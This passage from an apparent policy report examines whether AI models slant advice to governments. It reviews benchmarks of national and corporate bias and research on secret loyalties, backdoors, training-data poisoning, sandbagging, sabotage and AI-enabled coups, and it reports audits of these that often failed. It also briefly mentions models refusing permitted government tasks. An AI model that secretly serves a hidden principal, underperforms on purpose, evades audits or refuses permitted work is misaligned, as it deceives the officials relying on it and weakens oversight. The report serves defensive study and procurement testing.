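A ministry may find it harder to notice slant in newer Chinese models. Most of those Ozerov tested rarely refused to answer and often endorsed the official position instead. An official who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. Ozerov also found that, in routine tasks that didn't call for an opinion, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Officials can copy such terms into a briefing without noticing, which helps explain why Taiwan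 has funded its own model, TAIDE.

The slant can also affect answers about other countries. In an article for the policy institute CEPA, Cook reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek on questions about Estonia's security. The service concluded that the model concealed key information and inserted Chinese propaganda into its answers. The service has its own reasons to warn against a Chinese product, but it also knows better than most testers what an answer about Estonia's security should contain.

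### Advice on force and diplomacy

Whether a model would advise sending troops matters more to a defence ministry than the model's view of Tiananmen Square. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested models' strategic advice with 400 expert-written scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void and its neighbour insists that the matter is settled. The model must advise the first state either to accept the neighbour's position or to move forces quickly into the disputed area. The researchers put different pairs of countries into each scenario to produce 66,473 questions, which they gave to seven models that were current in 2024.

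The differences between models were statistically significant only on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were the most inclined to recommend force, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the least. GPT-4o was the most reluctant to recommend intervention, advising staying out in 28.6 per cent of the scenarios with three options, while Qwen2 and both Llama models recommended a high level of intervention about half the time or more. Answers on intervention varied too much between scenarios for these differences to be statistically significant.

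The advice also depended on which country received it. When the only choice was whether to use force, Qwen2, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. Models were also generally less likely to recommend intervention to China and Russia.

Two American models showed the same pattern as Qwen2, so its results probably don't reflect an attempt by a Chinese company to push Western governments towards war. More likely, the models learned from a great deal of writing about American and British military action and treated such action as typical of those countries. Jensen and colleagues also suspect the training data is the cause, though they did not test this.

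The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank where several of these researchers work, later added DeepSeek-V3 to the benchmark. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports that the model was significantly more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, and presents this as a tendency it shares with other Chinese models. But its preferences were also similar to those of Gemini and Llama 8B, and its advice to individual countries was indistinguishable from that of Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 70B. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that this hawkishness is specific to Chinese models.

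All of these models are now old, and the questions were only in English. The benchmark also has no correct answers, so it can show that two models would advise a government differently but not which advice is better. A defence ministry could still use the method on a current model, with scenarios that reflect its own doctrine.

In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models score two proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Each proposal stayed the same except for its foreign backer, which was the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. Chupilkin ran every combination ten times, first asking for the score alone and then for a score with a short justification. The table gives the average scores across both proposals.

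| Model | Request | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | With justification | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | Number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | With justification | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With justification | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
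| DeepSeek | Number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek | With justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

When the models gave only scores, DeepSeek appeared loyal to China. It scored the proposals just 0.4 points lower with China's backing than with America's, while GPT-5 scored them 13.9 points lower. When the models also had to give a one-sentence explanation, DeepSeek's gap grew to 13.3 points, close to GPT-5's 12.0, and its apparent loyalty disappeared.

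A lower score for a Chinese or Russian proposal may be justified. A state that reports its cyber incidents through a Russian-backed system has good reason to worry about who reads the reports, and Claude marked down Chinese and Russian backing much more for the cyber proposal than for the customs one. But if a ministry's analysts ask a model about a plan's technical merits and then make their own deduction for the backer, they may count the same risk twice.

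*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) tried to supply the correct answers that the earlier work lacked. It used 722 records from the UN Security Council and tested one model each from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral. All four were small or older models by late 2026.

In one of their five tests, the researchers asked the models which of two permanent members was more uncooperative or irresponsible in each of the council's eight functions, then compared the resulting ranking with one based on the countries' votes. All four models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, were harsher on China than the voting record was in six of the eight functions. In another test, Qwen3 also placed China too low on six of seven topics.

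This counts as bias only if the voting record is a fair measure of cooperation. The baseline comes from draft resolutions that the council did not adopt, and a country's score falls mainly when it votes against them. By this measure China ranks first among the five on human rights, which many diplomats would dispute. A model that ranks China lower may be using a broader idea of human rights than the council's votes measure.

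A third test has a firmer baseline because the researchers could compare the models' answers with real votes. The models had to cast each country's vote on 66 rejected drafts. A vote for a draft the country had opposed counted as +1, a vote against one it had supported as −1, and an error involving an abstention as half a point. All four models overstated the support of the United States, Britain and France. For the United States, Qwen3 scored +22.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored +16.0, so the Chinese model overstated American support more than the American model did. For China, GPT-4o-mini scored −30, while the other three models scored between +4 and +9.

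In the fourth test, the researchers told the models that a veto had blocked resolutions the council had actually adopted, and asked who was most likely to have cast it. Three of the models, including Qwen3, named Russia most often, while GPT-4o-mini most often named the United States. A fifth test compared the wording of headlines and found only slight differences. An official who used these models to predict a vote would have had good reason to check the record, whichever country the model came from.

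### Why a difference does not prove loyalty

Models from different regions differ in their politics. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models from late 2024 by having them describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how positive its own description was. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models were relatively favourable to people associated with Russia or the Soviet Union, and Chinese models were especially critical of China's opponents.

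The title claims more than the study's design can establish. Models from one region tend to share training text, supported languages and legal constraints as well as their creators' outlook, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to separate. YandexGPT, for example, officially supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may be a larger part of its training than of Claude's. The study also found significant differences among American models, and a division between Chinese models aimed at foreign users and those aimed at domestic users. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024), which placed models on a left-right scale, found no statistically significant link between region and ideology.

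A model's size alone can matter as much as its developer's nationality. In the CFPD benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B chose force at a 26 per cent higher rate than the 70B version, although Meta made both. If the smaller model had come from a developer in Beijing, analysts might easily have mistaken the gap for an effect of Chinese policy.

A slant would be better evidence of loyalty if it followed the home state's interests across many subjects and persisted when the language, wording and stated customer changed. The Chinese models have not shown this. DeepSeek's scores changed when Chupilkin asked for reasons, Kimi K2's agreement with the party was 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and Ozerov found that Chinese models typically leaned less towards China when they worked as agents inside coding software. The tests do show a slant on subjects that Beijing regulates. A ministry should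 expect it in advice on Taiwan, the South China Sea or the party's record, but has much less reason to expect it in advice on a customs platform. None of these tests could rule out a deliberately hidden loyalty, which might appear only in rare circumstances.

A slant can serve a foreign state even if nobody intended it. If a model plays down the risk of a Chinese blockade because of the articles in its training data, the error helps Beijing as much as if an official had ordered it. The cause still matters because it determines the remedy. Asking in English may reduce a slant that comes from Chinese text, but it won't counter an instruction that applies in every language.

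### Whether models favour the companies that built them

A provider's commercial interests can differ from its home government's interests. An American provider may want to sell to a country that the US government distrusts, or to avoid a rule that the government supports. Companies also have a direct motive to influence their models' output about products, since they may earn money from recommendations.

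*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how models discuss news stories about controversies at AI companies. Its score runs from −1, for a model completely hostile to its own maker and completely favourable to other companies, to +1, for the reverse. Some models played down their own maker's controversies more than other companies'. A usable model could never score near +1, because everyone would notice its favouritism, so even a small positive score may matter.

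The results for forecasts are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied which company was tagged in the post they were responding to. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 per cent higher when the post tagged Anthropic. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9 per cent lower when it tagged Google. A ministry that assumed every model's forecasts favour its developer would therefore have adjusted Gemini's estimate in the wrong direction.

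A model can favour a company because it has been told that it is that company's model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models either their true identity or that they were another company's model, then tested which company they associated with good things. The models favoured the company that matched the identity they had been given. The differences between identities exceeded one standard deviation, which is large by the standards of psychology. Like Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, this suggests that a model can favour a company without being deliberately trained to do so. But the experiment does not show that associating a company with pleasant words leads a model to recommend weak regulation for it.

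### Asking a provider's model how to regulate the provider

Suppose a ministry uses a provider's model to draft a law on advanced AI. The ministry is considering mandatory audits by outside experts before each release, liability for damage, or a duty to publish test results. The provider already publishes its results, so the last option would require almost no change from it.

The model could describe the cost of audits in detail but their benefits in one sentence, choose precedents in which strict rules failed, or leave out liability. The training text alone could cause this, because AI companies and their trade associations publish a great deal about AI regulation. A human lobbyist could slant advice to the ministry in the same way, but the lobbyist's letter would carry the company's name.

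The ministry should first work out what the provider wants. A large company may oppose audits because they delay its products, or support them because smaller rivals cannot afford them. Its submissions to public consultations are a better guide than guesswork. If the provider has lobbied against audits but its model still recommends them, the ministry can give that recommendation more weight, for the reason set out in Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model.

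The ministry can also change the company's name, much as *Value Leakage* did, and ask how strict the audits should be on a scale of 0 to 10. One version of the question uses the provider's name, and the other uses a rival's name for an otherwise identical company. Suppose the average answer is 5.5 for the provider and 6.0 for the rival, and the answers for each name have a standard deviation of 1.5. With ten answers for each name, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/10), or 0.67, so the gap could easily be chance. With 100 answers for each, the standard error is 0.21, and the same gap would be hard to dismiss as chance.

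The ministry's test questions should look like ordinary drafting work. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, they more often recognised that they were being tested and reasoned about which answer the tester expected. The ministry should also repeat the questions after telling the model that it is another company's product. If the advice changes, the identity given to the model is influencing it.

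These checks would not reveal a slant in favour of the whole industry. If the model recommends lenient audits for every AI company, changing the company's name will not change the advice. Asking a rival's model may not help either, since rivals can share an interest in light rules. The ministry would need a comparison from outside the industry, such as an independent auditor's estimate of what an audit costs or a list of options from people who want stricter rules. It could then ask the model to criticise those options, which is safer than asking it which options exist.

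For this decision, the ministry probably gains little by letting the model recommend an option. It can still use the model to summarise consultation responses or compare foreign laws, where officials can check the result against the documents. The choice between audits and liability also depends on how much risk the public should bear, and the provider has no special knowledge of that.

### Whether slanted advice changes decisions

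A slant harms a state only if it changes what somebody does. In 2025, Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington published an experiment on whether slanted models influence people, with about 300 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant discussed political questions with a left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral model. In one task they gave opinions on little-known policies, and in another they acted as a mayor and divided a city's budget. Those who talked to a slanted model moved towards its position, even when it leaned against their own party. Participants who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

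The budget task resembles government work, but the participants lacked the experience, the colleagues to consult and the stake in the outcome that officials usually have. A recommendation on troops or sanctions also passes through several people before a minister sees it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a slanted model would influence a defence ministry, and the effect is probably smaller where officials know the subject well.

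Officials may be more like the participants when a subject is unfamiliar to them. An Estonian analyst who has studied Russia for ten years would probably notice what DeepSeek leaves out about Estonia's security, but a civil servant who took over AI regulation last month might not notice that the model had left out liability. Review by colleagues also protects a ministry less if they all consult the same model, as they might in the Pentagon team whose standing order is to run every piece of work through AI.

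## Hidden loyalties and what a government can test for

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone deliberately trained it to serve a person, company or state other than its user and concealed this from the user. Researchers usually call this a secret loyalty, and they call the beneficiary the principal. Unlike ordinary slant, it is both deliberate and concealed. China's content rules produce an open slant, and training text usually produces an accidental one. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views to illustrate what a secret loyalty might look like in a deployed model. But if xAI's explanation is right, nobody intended the behaviour, so it doesn't meet the agenda's definition.

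A backdoor, the simplest relative of a hidden loyalty, makes a model do one fixed thing when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and choose its own means. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that models could not yet do this but might soon. Experimenters have so far built narrow loyalties, which help one principal under limited conditions. A narrow loyalty could still corrupt strategic advice. A model that gave a ministry sound advice on everything except one border dispute could be in routine use for years without arousing suspicion.

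### Who could plant one

A provider's leaders have the best opportunity to give a model a hidden loyalty, because they control the whole of training. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that if AI systems take over their work, a very small group could succeed without them. It also argues that the head of an AI company could build military systems that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the armed forces have adopted them. Models that help to build their successors could also pass the loyalty on.

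This argument depends on AI replacing the people who could refuse an order. A model that only gives advice has not replaced them, since a general can still reject its advice. But advice can help the party a model is secretly loyal to even without a coup, for instance by persuading a government to delay a mobilisation for a week.

A few engineers with access to training could plant a loyalty without their employer's knowledge. An intruder could do it by tampering with the training data, which is Banerjee and Aarne's main concern. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got text into DeepSeek R1's training data that let users bypass the model's safeguards. Both cases involved much simpler behaviour than a loyalty, but they suggest that a ministry cannot infer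 the source of a threat from the provider's nationality, because a third country could tamper with an American model.

The home state could also order a company to build in a hidden loyalty, or press it to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the US executive branch buys models, licenses the export of the chips that companies need and runs the bodies that test models for the government. A company that depends on the executive branch in these ways may try to please officials without being ordered to. The foundation worries about a model that serves American officials against other Americans, but a foreign customer has at least as much reason to worry. American testers would want to find a loyalty to China, but they would have little reason to tell a foreign ministry about a loyalty to the US government.

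### Whether the risk of exposure is enough

Providers have a strong reason not to plant a hidden loyalty, because they might be caught. A company whose customers discovered one would lose its government contracts and perhaps its whole business, and any employee who knew could expose it. Banerjee and Aarne accept that companies have reputational reasons to prevent such tampering. The deterrent is strongest for the leaders of a large company that already earns a great deal honestly.

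The deterrent is weaker for everyone other than the company. An engineer risks a job and prosecution but not the company's value, and an intruder abroad may risk nothing. A home state can also protect a company that cooperates with it. Even for the company, the deterrent depends on the chance of discovery. If exposure would cost it $100 billion but has only a 1 per cent chance, the expected cost is $1 billion. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that market pressure may restrain loyalties that customers can see, but that secret ones are designed to escape it. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because victims of successful sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to, as Banerjee notes elsewhere.

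Governments have bought covertly compromised equipment before. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption devices to some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* reports that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its devices so they could easily read customers' messages. According to Swissinfo, the company used Swiss neutrality as a selling point.

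There were warning signs long before journalists revealed the full story in 2020, half a century after the purchase. Iran detained a Crypto representative for several months in 1992, and the BND allegedly paid $1 million for his release. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* quotes an intelligence expert who says this was one reason the BND left the operation a year later. Swiss intelligence knew about the CIA's role from 1993. It used the knowledge to decrypt foreign communications itself and did not inform the responsible minister, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The risk of exposure did not deter the owners, who presumably valued the messages far more than the company's reputation.

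AI models differ from Crypto's devices in several ways, some of which favour the customer. The devices leaked messages without changing anything the customer could see, whereas a disloyal model has to change its advice, and a ministry can save the answers, repeat its questions and compare the results. Providers also replace their models every few months, so a loyalty would have to survive each replacement or be planted again. But an expert who took a Crypto device apart could in principle find the weakness in its design, while nobody can reliably detect a loyalty by inspecting a model's billions of weights. The Crypto affair is also a closer precedent for spying on governments than for slanting the advice they receive, and a company that provides ordinary hosted access receives a government's questions without having to rig anything.

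### Concealed behaviour that survives training

In the best-known demonstration of a backdoor in a language model, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training that targeted it could teach the models to hide it instead. Those models are now old, and the backdoor did not serve any particular person or organisation.

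Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, came closer to the danger that concerns governments. They made three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act in about 70 per cent of test conversations. When the conversation concerned a different politician, they did so in at most 1 per cent. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. All three models are small by current standards, and encouragement of violence is much easier to recognise than an overly pessimistic assessment of an ally.

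### Why random questions miss a rare condition

If a model shows a disposition in one prompt out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it ((1 − 1/100,000)^10,000). To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs about 300,000 prompts, which is roughly three divided by the frequency.

The same disposition could appear every day once the model is widely used. If each of the 3 million people with access to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform sent one prompt a day, the disposition would appear about 30 times a day.

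Even 300,000 prompts are enough to reveal a hidden loyalty only if they resemble real ones and the tester recognises the behaviour. If the loyalty appears only in a real crisis, or with a style of document used only inside the ministry, the test prompts may never trigger it. A tester may also see the behaviour and miss its meaning, because a single answer advising patience with the provider's home state looks like an ordinary judgement, and the pattern appears only across many matched questions. Models can also sometimes detect a test and behave differently.

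A ministry can improve its chances of finding a hidden loyalty by testing for specific ones. It can list the principals it suspects, such as the provider's owner or home state, and the circumstances in which each would benefit. It can then write prompts about these and swap the names, as it would to test for commercial bias. Lamerton and Roger tried this on one of their models with prompts that named both a politician and the condition. The model showed the loyal behaviour in 18 per cent of answers about the politician it was loyal to and in 4 to 8 per cent of answers about each of four others.

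To test 50 possible principals under 200 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, the ministry would need 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search of this kind impractical. A large intelligence agency could probably run that many automated conversations, but it would still find nothing if the right condition was missing from its list.

### What auditors have found

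Auditors who can only question a model do badly unless they already suspect the right principal. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, from asking the model about its loyalty to making it continue a confession the auditor had started. None worked when the auditor did not know which politician the model served, even if the auditor knew the condition. Once the auditor knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on one model and less often on the others, but a few successes in 30 attempts are enough to justify a closer look. For a ministry, a good guess about who would want to corrupt its advice may therefore be more useful than thousands of general questions.

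*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had been trained not to admit. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had the model complete a wide variety of texts. Both figures are generous because the investigator could submit ten guesses. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

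Another behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which would matter to a ministry using a provider's model to draft an AI law. In the models that were easiest to audit, the investigator found this scepticism in only one of 16 runs with chat alone but in 15 of 16 with the better tools. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

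False accusations were a serious problem in an exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two that concealed abilities and wrongly flagged all three that didn't, partly because the first team had given the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

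The auditors then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two out of five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both deliberately underperforming models, although it sometimes improved the others too. A ministry could use this method to check whether a model is deliberately translating badly, but could not easily use it to check advice on an alliance, because there is no agreed correct answer to train on.

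The best result comes from the easiest case, in which the models were trained to sabotage but not to hide it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of three versions of Claude trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher, helped by an automated agent that produced about 2,100 test conversations, correctly distinguished these three from two innocent models within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations. A ministry that relied on an automated audit report might therefore have cleared two models that had openly said they intended to cause harm.

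### Answers, weights and training records

A buyer's chances depend on how much of the model and its history the provider makes available.

| Access | What the buyer can do | What can still escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Ask matched questions, change names and languages, run automated conversations | Any condition it does not try; a different version that the provider gives to other users |
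| Weights | Keep one version fixed, train it further, inspect its internal calculations, monitor them during use | A loyalty that looks like ordinary knowledge of the principal |
| Weights and training records | Search the data for suspicious examples, trace odd behaviour to its source | Harmless-looking data that carries the behaviour; records that the provider leaves out |

A buyer that has the weights can use a probe, a simple program that classifies the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which probes detected a sleeper agent's hidden behaviour, even though the researchers had trained them without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. This could partly solve the sampling problem, because a ministry that uses a probe to monitor every real question doesn't have to find the rare condition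 in advance.

Probes are not yet dependable, however. In the British exercise they detected deception in one of the guilty models, but they also raised false alarms over the harmless habits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. A competent foreign policy adviser has to know a lot about the Chinese president, and it is hard to tell that knowledge from a disposition to serve him. Because these methods depend on the prompts the model is processing, *Weight Oracles* (2026) proposes training another language model to read the weights directly, but that work is at an early stage.

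Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much inspecting a model's internals helps. In *AuditBench*, tools for inspecting internals were less successful than the best questioning tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that such inspection tools and a search of the training data were key to uncovering one model's hidden goal. Anthropic's AI investigator found the goal in 13 per cent of single runs and 42 per cent when it pooled the findings of many runs. Of the four human teams that had investigated the same model earlier, three found the goal, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the team that failed could only question the model.

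Access to training data probably explains part of the difference, since Anthropic's investigator could search it and the one in *AuditBench* could not. How a behaviour gets into a model also affects which tools find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from such contests may not carry over to behaviour that develops naturally. A hidden loyalty is also planted deliberately, but an intelligence service could hide one with more skill and patience than researchers building a test.

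Lamerton and Roger had more success with training records than with questions. They took random samples of 100 training conversations and had another model rate how suspicious each conversation was. When one in eight conversations promoted the loyalty, five of the seven with the highest rating were among them. When one in 32 did, one of the three with the highest rating was among them, which would still have been enough to start an investigation. A real attacker might need a far smaller share. If only 250 documents out of many millions are malicious, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain none, so the buyer would have to search the whole collection.

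Records are also more useful for detecting a loyalty planted by an intruder or a rogue engineer than one planted by the provider's own leaders. A provider that fears intruders or rogue engineers has good reason to keep full records and search them. But if its leaders planted the loyalty, they control the records that the customer receives.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that before a model's release, even outside auditors can generally do no more than question it. A ministry that rents an American model usually faces the same limit, unless its contract provides for a deeper audit. If it downloads a Chinese open-weight model, it gets the weights, though seldom the training data. It can therefore inspect the Chinese model, which has a known slant, more thoroughly than the American model it may prefer to trust.

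### Who should do the testing

Independent auditors can obtain access that a provider would refuse a single customer, and they can spread the cost across many customers. The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to give this task to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body outside the president's control. This would help detect a hidden loyalty to the American executive branch. A foreign ministry would still rely on an institution of the provider's home state, so it would do better with its own institute or one it shares with other customers.

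Auditors also need tools that do not come from the company they are investigating. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to obtain their evaluation tools independently, because an attacker with access to training could compromise the monitor as well as the model. This is hard to do. The investigator in *AuditBench* and the model that screened Lamerton and Roger's training data were both Claude Haiku 4.5. That was reasonable for tests on Llama and Qwen, but a ministry could not rely on the same tool to rule out hidden loyalties in Claude.

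No outside auditor can test a model on a ministry's real work without seeing that work. The sabotaging models at Anthropic misbehaved mostly on the company's own tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to tell them from benign models without realistic examples of those tasks. A ministry could write similar examples from its own cables and plans. But if it has only hosted access, it must send those examples to the provider's or a cloud company's computers, and the test could reveal what the ministry is worried about.

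## What a provider can see and change inside a classified deployment

A government can test a model on its real work without showing that work to the provider if the model runs on a network the provider cannot reach. The Pentagon used Claude this way from March 2025 until it moved its classified work to other companies in 2026. The dispute behind that move put details of the arrangement into court records that a supplier and its customer would normally keep secret. Most of them appear in Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August 2026, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin took the technical facts largely from declarations by two Anthropic executives, who wanted to show that their company was harmless. But the Pentagon, which controls the networks and had strong reason to prove the executives wrong, offered no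 evidence against them.

### From the provider to a secret network

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic built exclusively for American national security customers, so a foreign ministry could not have bought it. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second lawsuit, the company trained Claude Gov to work with classified material that the commercial Claude may refuse to handle. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

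When a version of the model was ready, Anthropic handed it to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud company that would host the model then tested its security and behaviour. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with people's answers and with baseline results for AI models. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, and only responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

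Once the Pentagon had approved and deployed a version of the model, its weights stayed fixed, and Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. A monitoring program gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare therefore rested only on a contract. If an officer had broken one, the company would have had no technical means of preventing or detecting it.

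Anthropic also could not send small updates, as makers of ordinary software do. It had to train a new model to replace the old one, and the new model had to go through testing and approval again.

| Stage | Who can read prompts | Who can change the model's behaviour | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and delivery | Nobody, since officers have not used it yet | Anthropic | Anthropic, by not delivering |
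| Testing | The Pentagon and the cloud host, which write the test prompts | Anthropic, by supplying a revised model | The Pentagon, by refusing approval |
| Use | The Pentagon, and contractors and the host as far as it lets them | The Pentagon and its contractors, through the operating instructions | The Pentagon, the contractor or the host |
| Replacement | The same parties as during use | Anthropic, through the new version | Anthropic can withhold the new version; the Pentagon can reject it |

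The table's entries for contractors and cloud hosts follow from their role in running the software and the computers, so Lin did not have to decide what they could do.

### What became of the Pentagon's fears

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's case against Claude in a memorandum of 2 March 2026. He mainly feared that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government later offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this, and Lin treated the point as conceded.

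Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A model with fixed weights cannot drift in this way, but its advice can go out of date because the provider isn't updating it. For example, a model trained before a coup will keep describing the old government unless officers give it newer documents.

His fear of "hidden biases or backdoors" lasted longest. The government argued in court that AI models are opaque, so a new version could contain a change that testers would struggle to find. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. Lin replied that the Pentagon tested every version and decided when to install it. The government had not shown that these tests were inadequate, and it did not claim that its audit of the installed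 Claude had found anything malicious.

The lack of evidence against the tests was enough for the court, but it does not show that the tests would find a hidden loyalty. Prompts that imitate routine staff work could easily miss one. Michael's concern about hidden bias was therefore reasonable, but it applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

The government did not concede as much in the second lawsuit, which was before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Michael filed a declaration there listing ways Anthropic could affect its models after delivery as well as before. He mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances, and Anthropic answered that only the Pentagon could give them access and that they would work under the Pentagon's instructions and supervision. If that is right, the customer can control this risk, although it cannot easily send the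 engineers away when it needs them to fix a fault.

### What the provider decides before delivery

In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit ordered both sides in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to explain whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. Anthropic answered that it could influence the Pentagon's use of them only before deployment. That answer eases concern about interference during an operation more than concern about advice, because by the time a model is deployed, its provider has already made most of the choices that shape its advice.

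Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", written principles on matters such as how to weigh helpfulness against possible harm and how to respect privacy and political freedom. It also trains Claude to refuse some tasks outright, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons. Because these refusals are trained into the model, they still apply in a classified deployment, even if an officer ignores the contract. In its September opinion, the D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once.

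In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its contractors to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The agency could see the refusals. But the kind of training that causes them also affects how much weight a model gives to the risk of escalation, and a general reading its advice would have no reason to see that as a restriction.

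A customer can avoid a provider's latest training choices by keeping the version it has, but eventually it has to accept them or fall behind. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's remark that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

A ministry with a classified deployment can choose when to adopt a new version of the model. Before anyone relies on the new version, the ministry can run it and the old one on the same questions and look for changes. If the new version is more pessimistic about an ally that has done nothing new, analysts can investigate. A ministry with hosted access can make this comparison only while the provider keeps the old version available.

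A sealed copy also limits how a provider can slant the model's advice. If the provider can't see the ministry's questions or change the model after the ministry asks them, the provider has to set any rule for slanting the answers in advance, as the sender does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model. The ministry therefore has less reason to fear advice slanted to influence a particular negotiation.

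A provider can still learn about a classified deployment from people, even when it cannot see the network. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Since Anthropic could not see the prompts, the executive must have guessed that Claude was involved or heard about it, perhaps from the press or Palantir. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use.

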